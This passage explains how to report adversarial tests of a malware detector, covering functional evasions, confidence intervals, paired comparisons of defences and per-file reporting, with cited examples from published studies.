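Altered versions of 74 files passed the detector, but only 66 still worked. The other eight count as failed attacks. Treating them as evasions would have lowered the detection rate to 50.4%.

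The interval comes from a standard approximation for a share p of n files:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.536 and n = 250, the interval is 53.6% plus or minus about 6 points. This margin covers only the chance variation in which files ended up in the test. Training the detector again or testing it on another month's malware could move the result further, and repeating the test across training runs and months shows by how much. A test on 250 files from a few malware families also gives less information than a test on 250 unrelated files.

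The row supports the conclusion that this attacker can substantially reduce detection of malware like the test files. It doesn't show that the detector will always catch about half, because a better search with the same 20 queries might get more files through. It also doesn't cover attackers who can remove code, see scores or inspect the model. Showing that the defence helped would require a matching row for the undefended detector, with its threshold also set to 1% false positives.

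Suppose another defence catches 145 of the same 250 files, or 58%. The difference between the two defences may be more than chance even though their intervals overlap. Because both faced the same files, the tester should look at how often they disagreed. If the second defence caught 13 files that the first missed, and missed only 2 that the first caught, equally good defences would show a gap at least that large less than 1% of the time. If the counts were 56 and 45, the difference would still be 11 files, but equally good defences would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so the tester should also publish the result for each file.

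Giving counts alongside percentages also helps readers catch errors. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi report attacking all 3,104 malicious apps in their test set, but a random 20% of the 11,583 malicious apps they collected would be about 2,317. Carlini and colleagues also ask developers to release the trained model and the code. When some of them re-examined the defences published at a 2018 conference, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.
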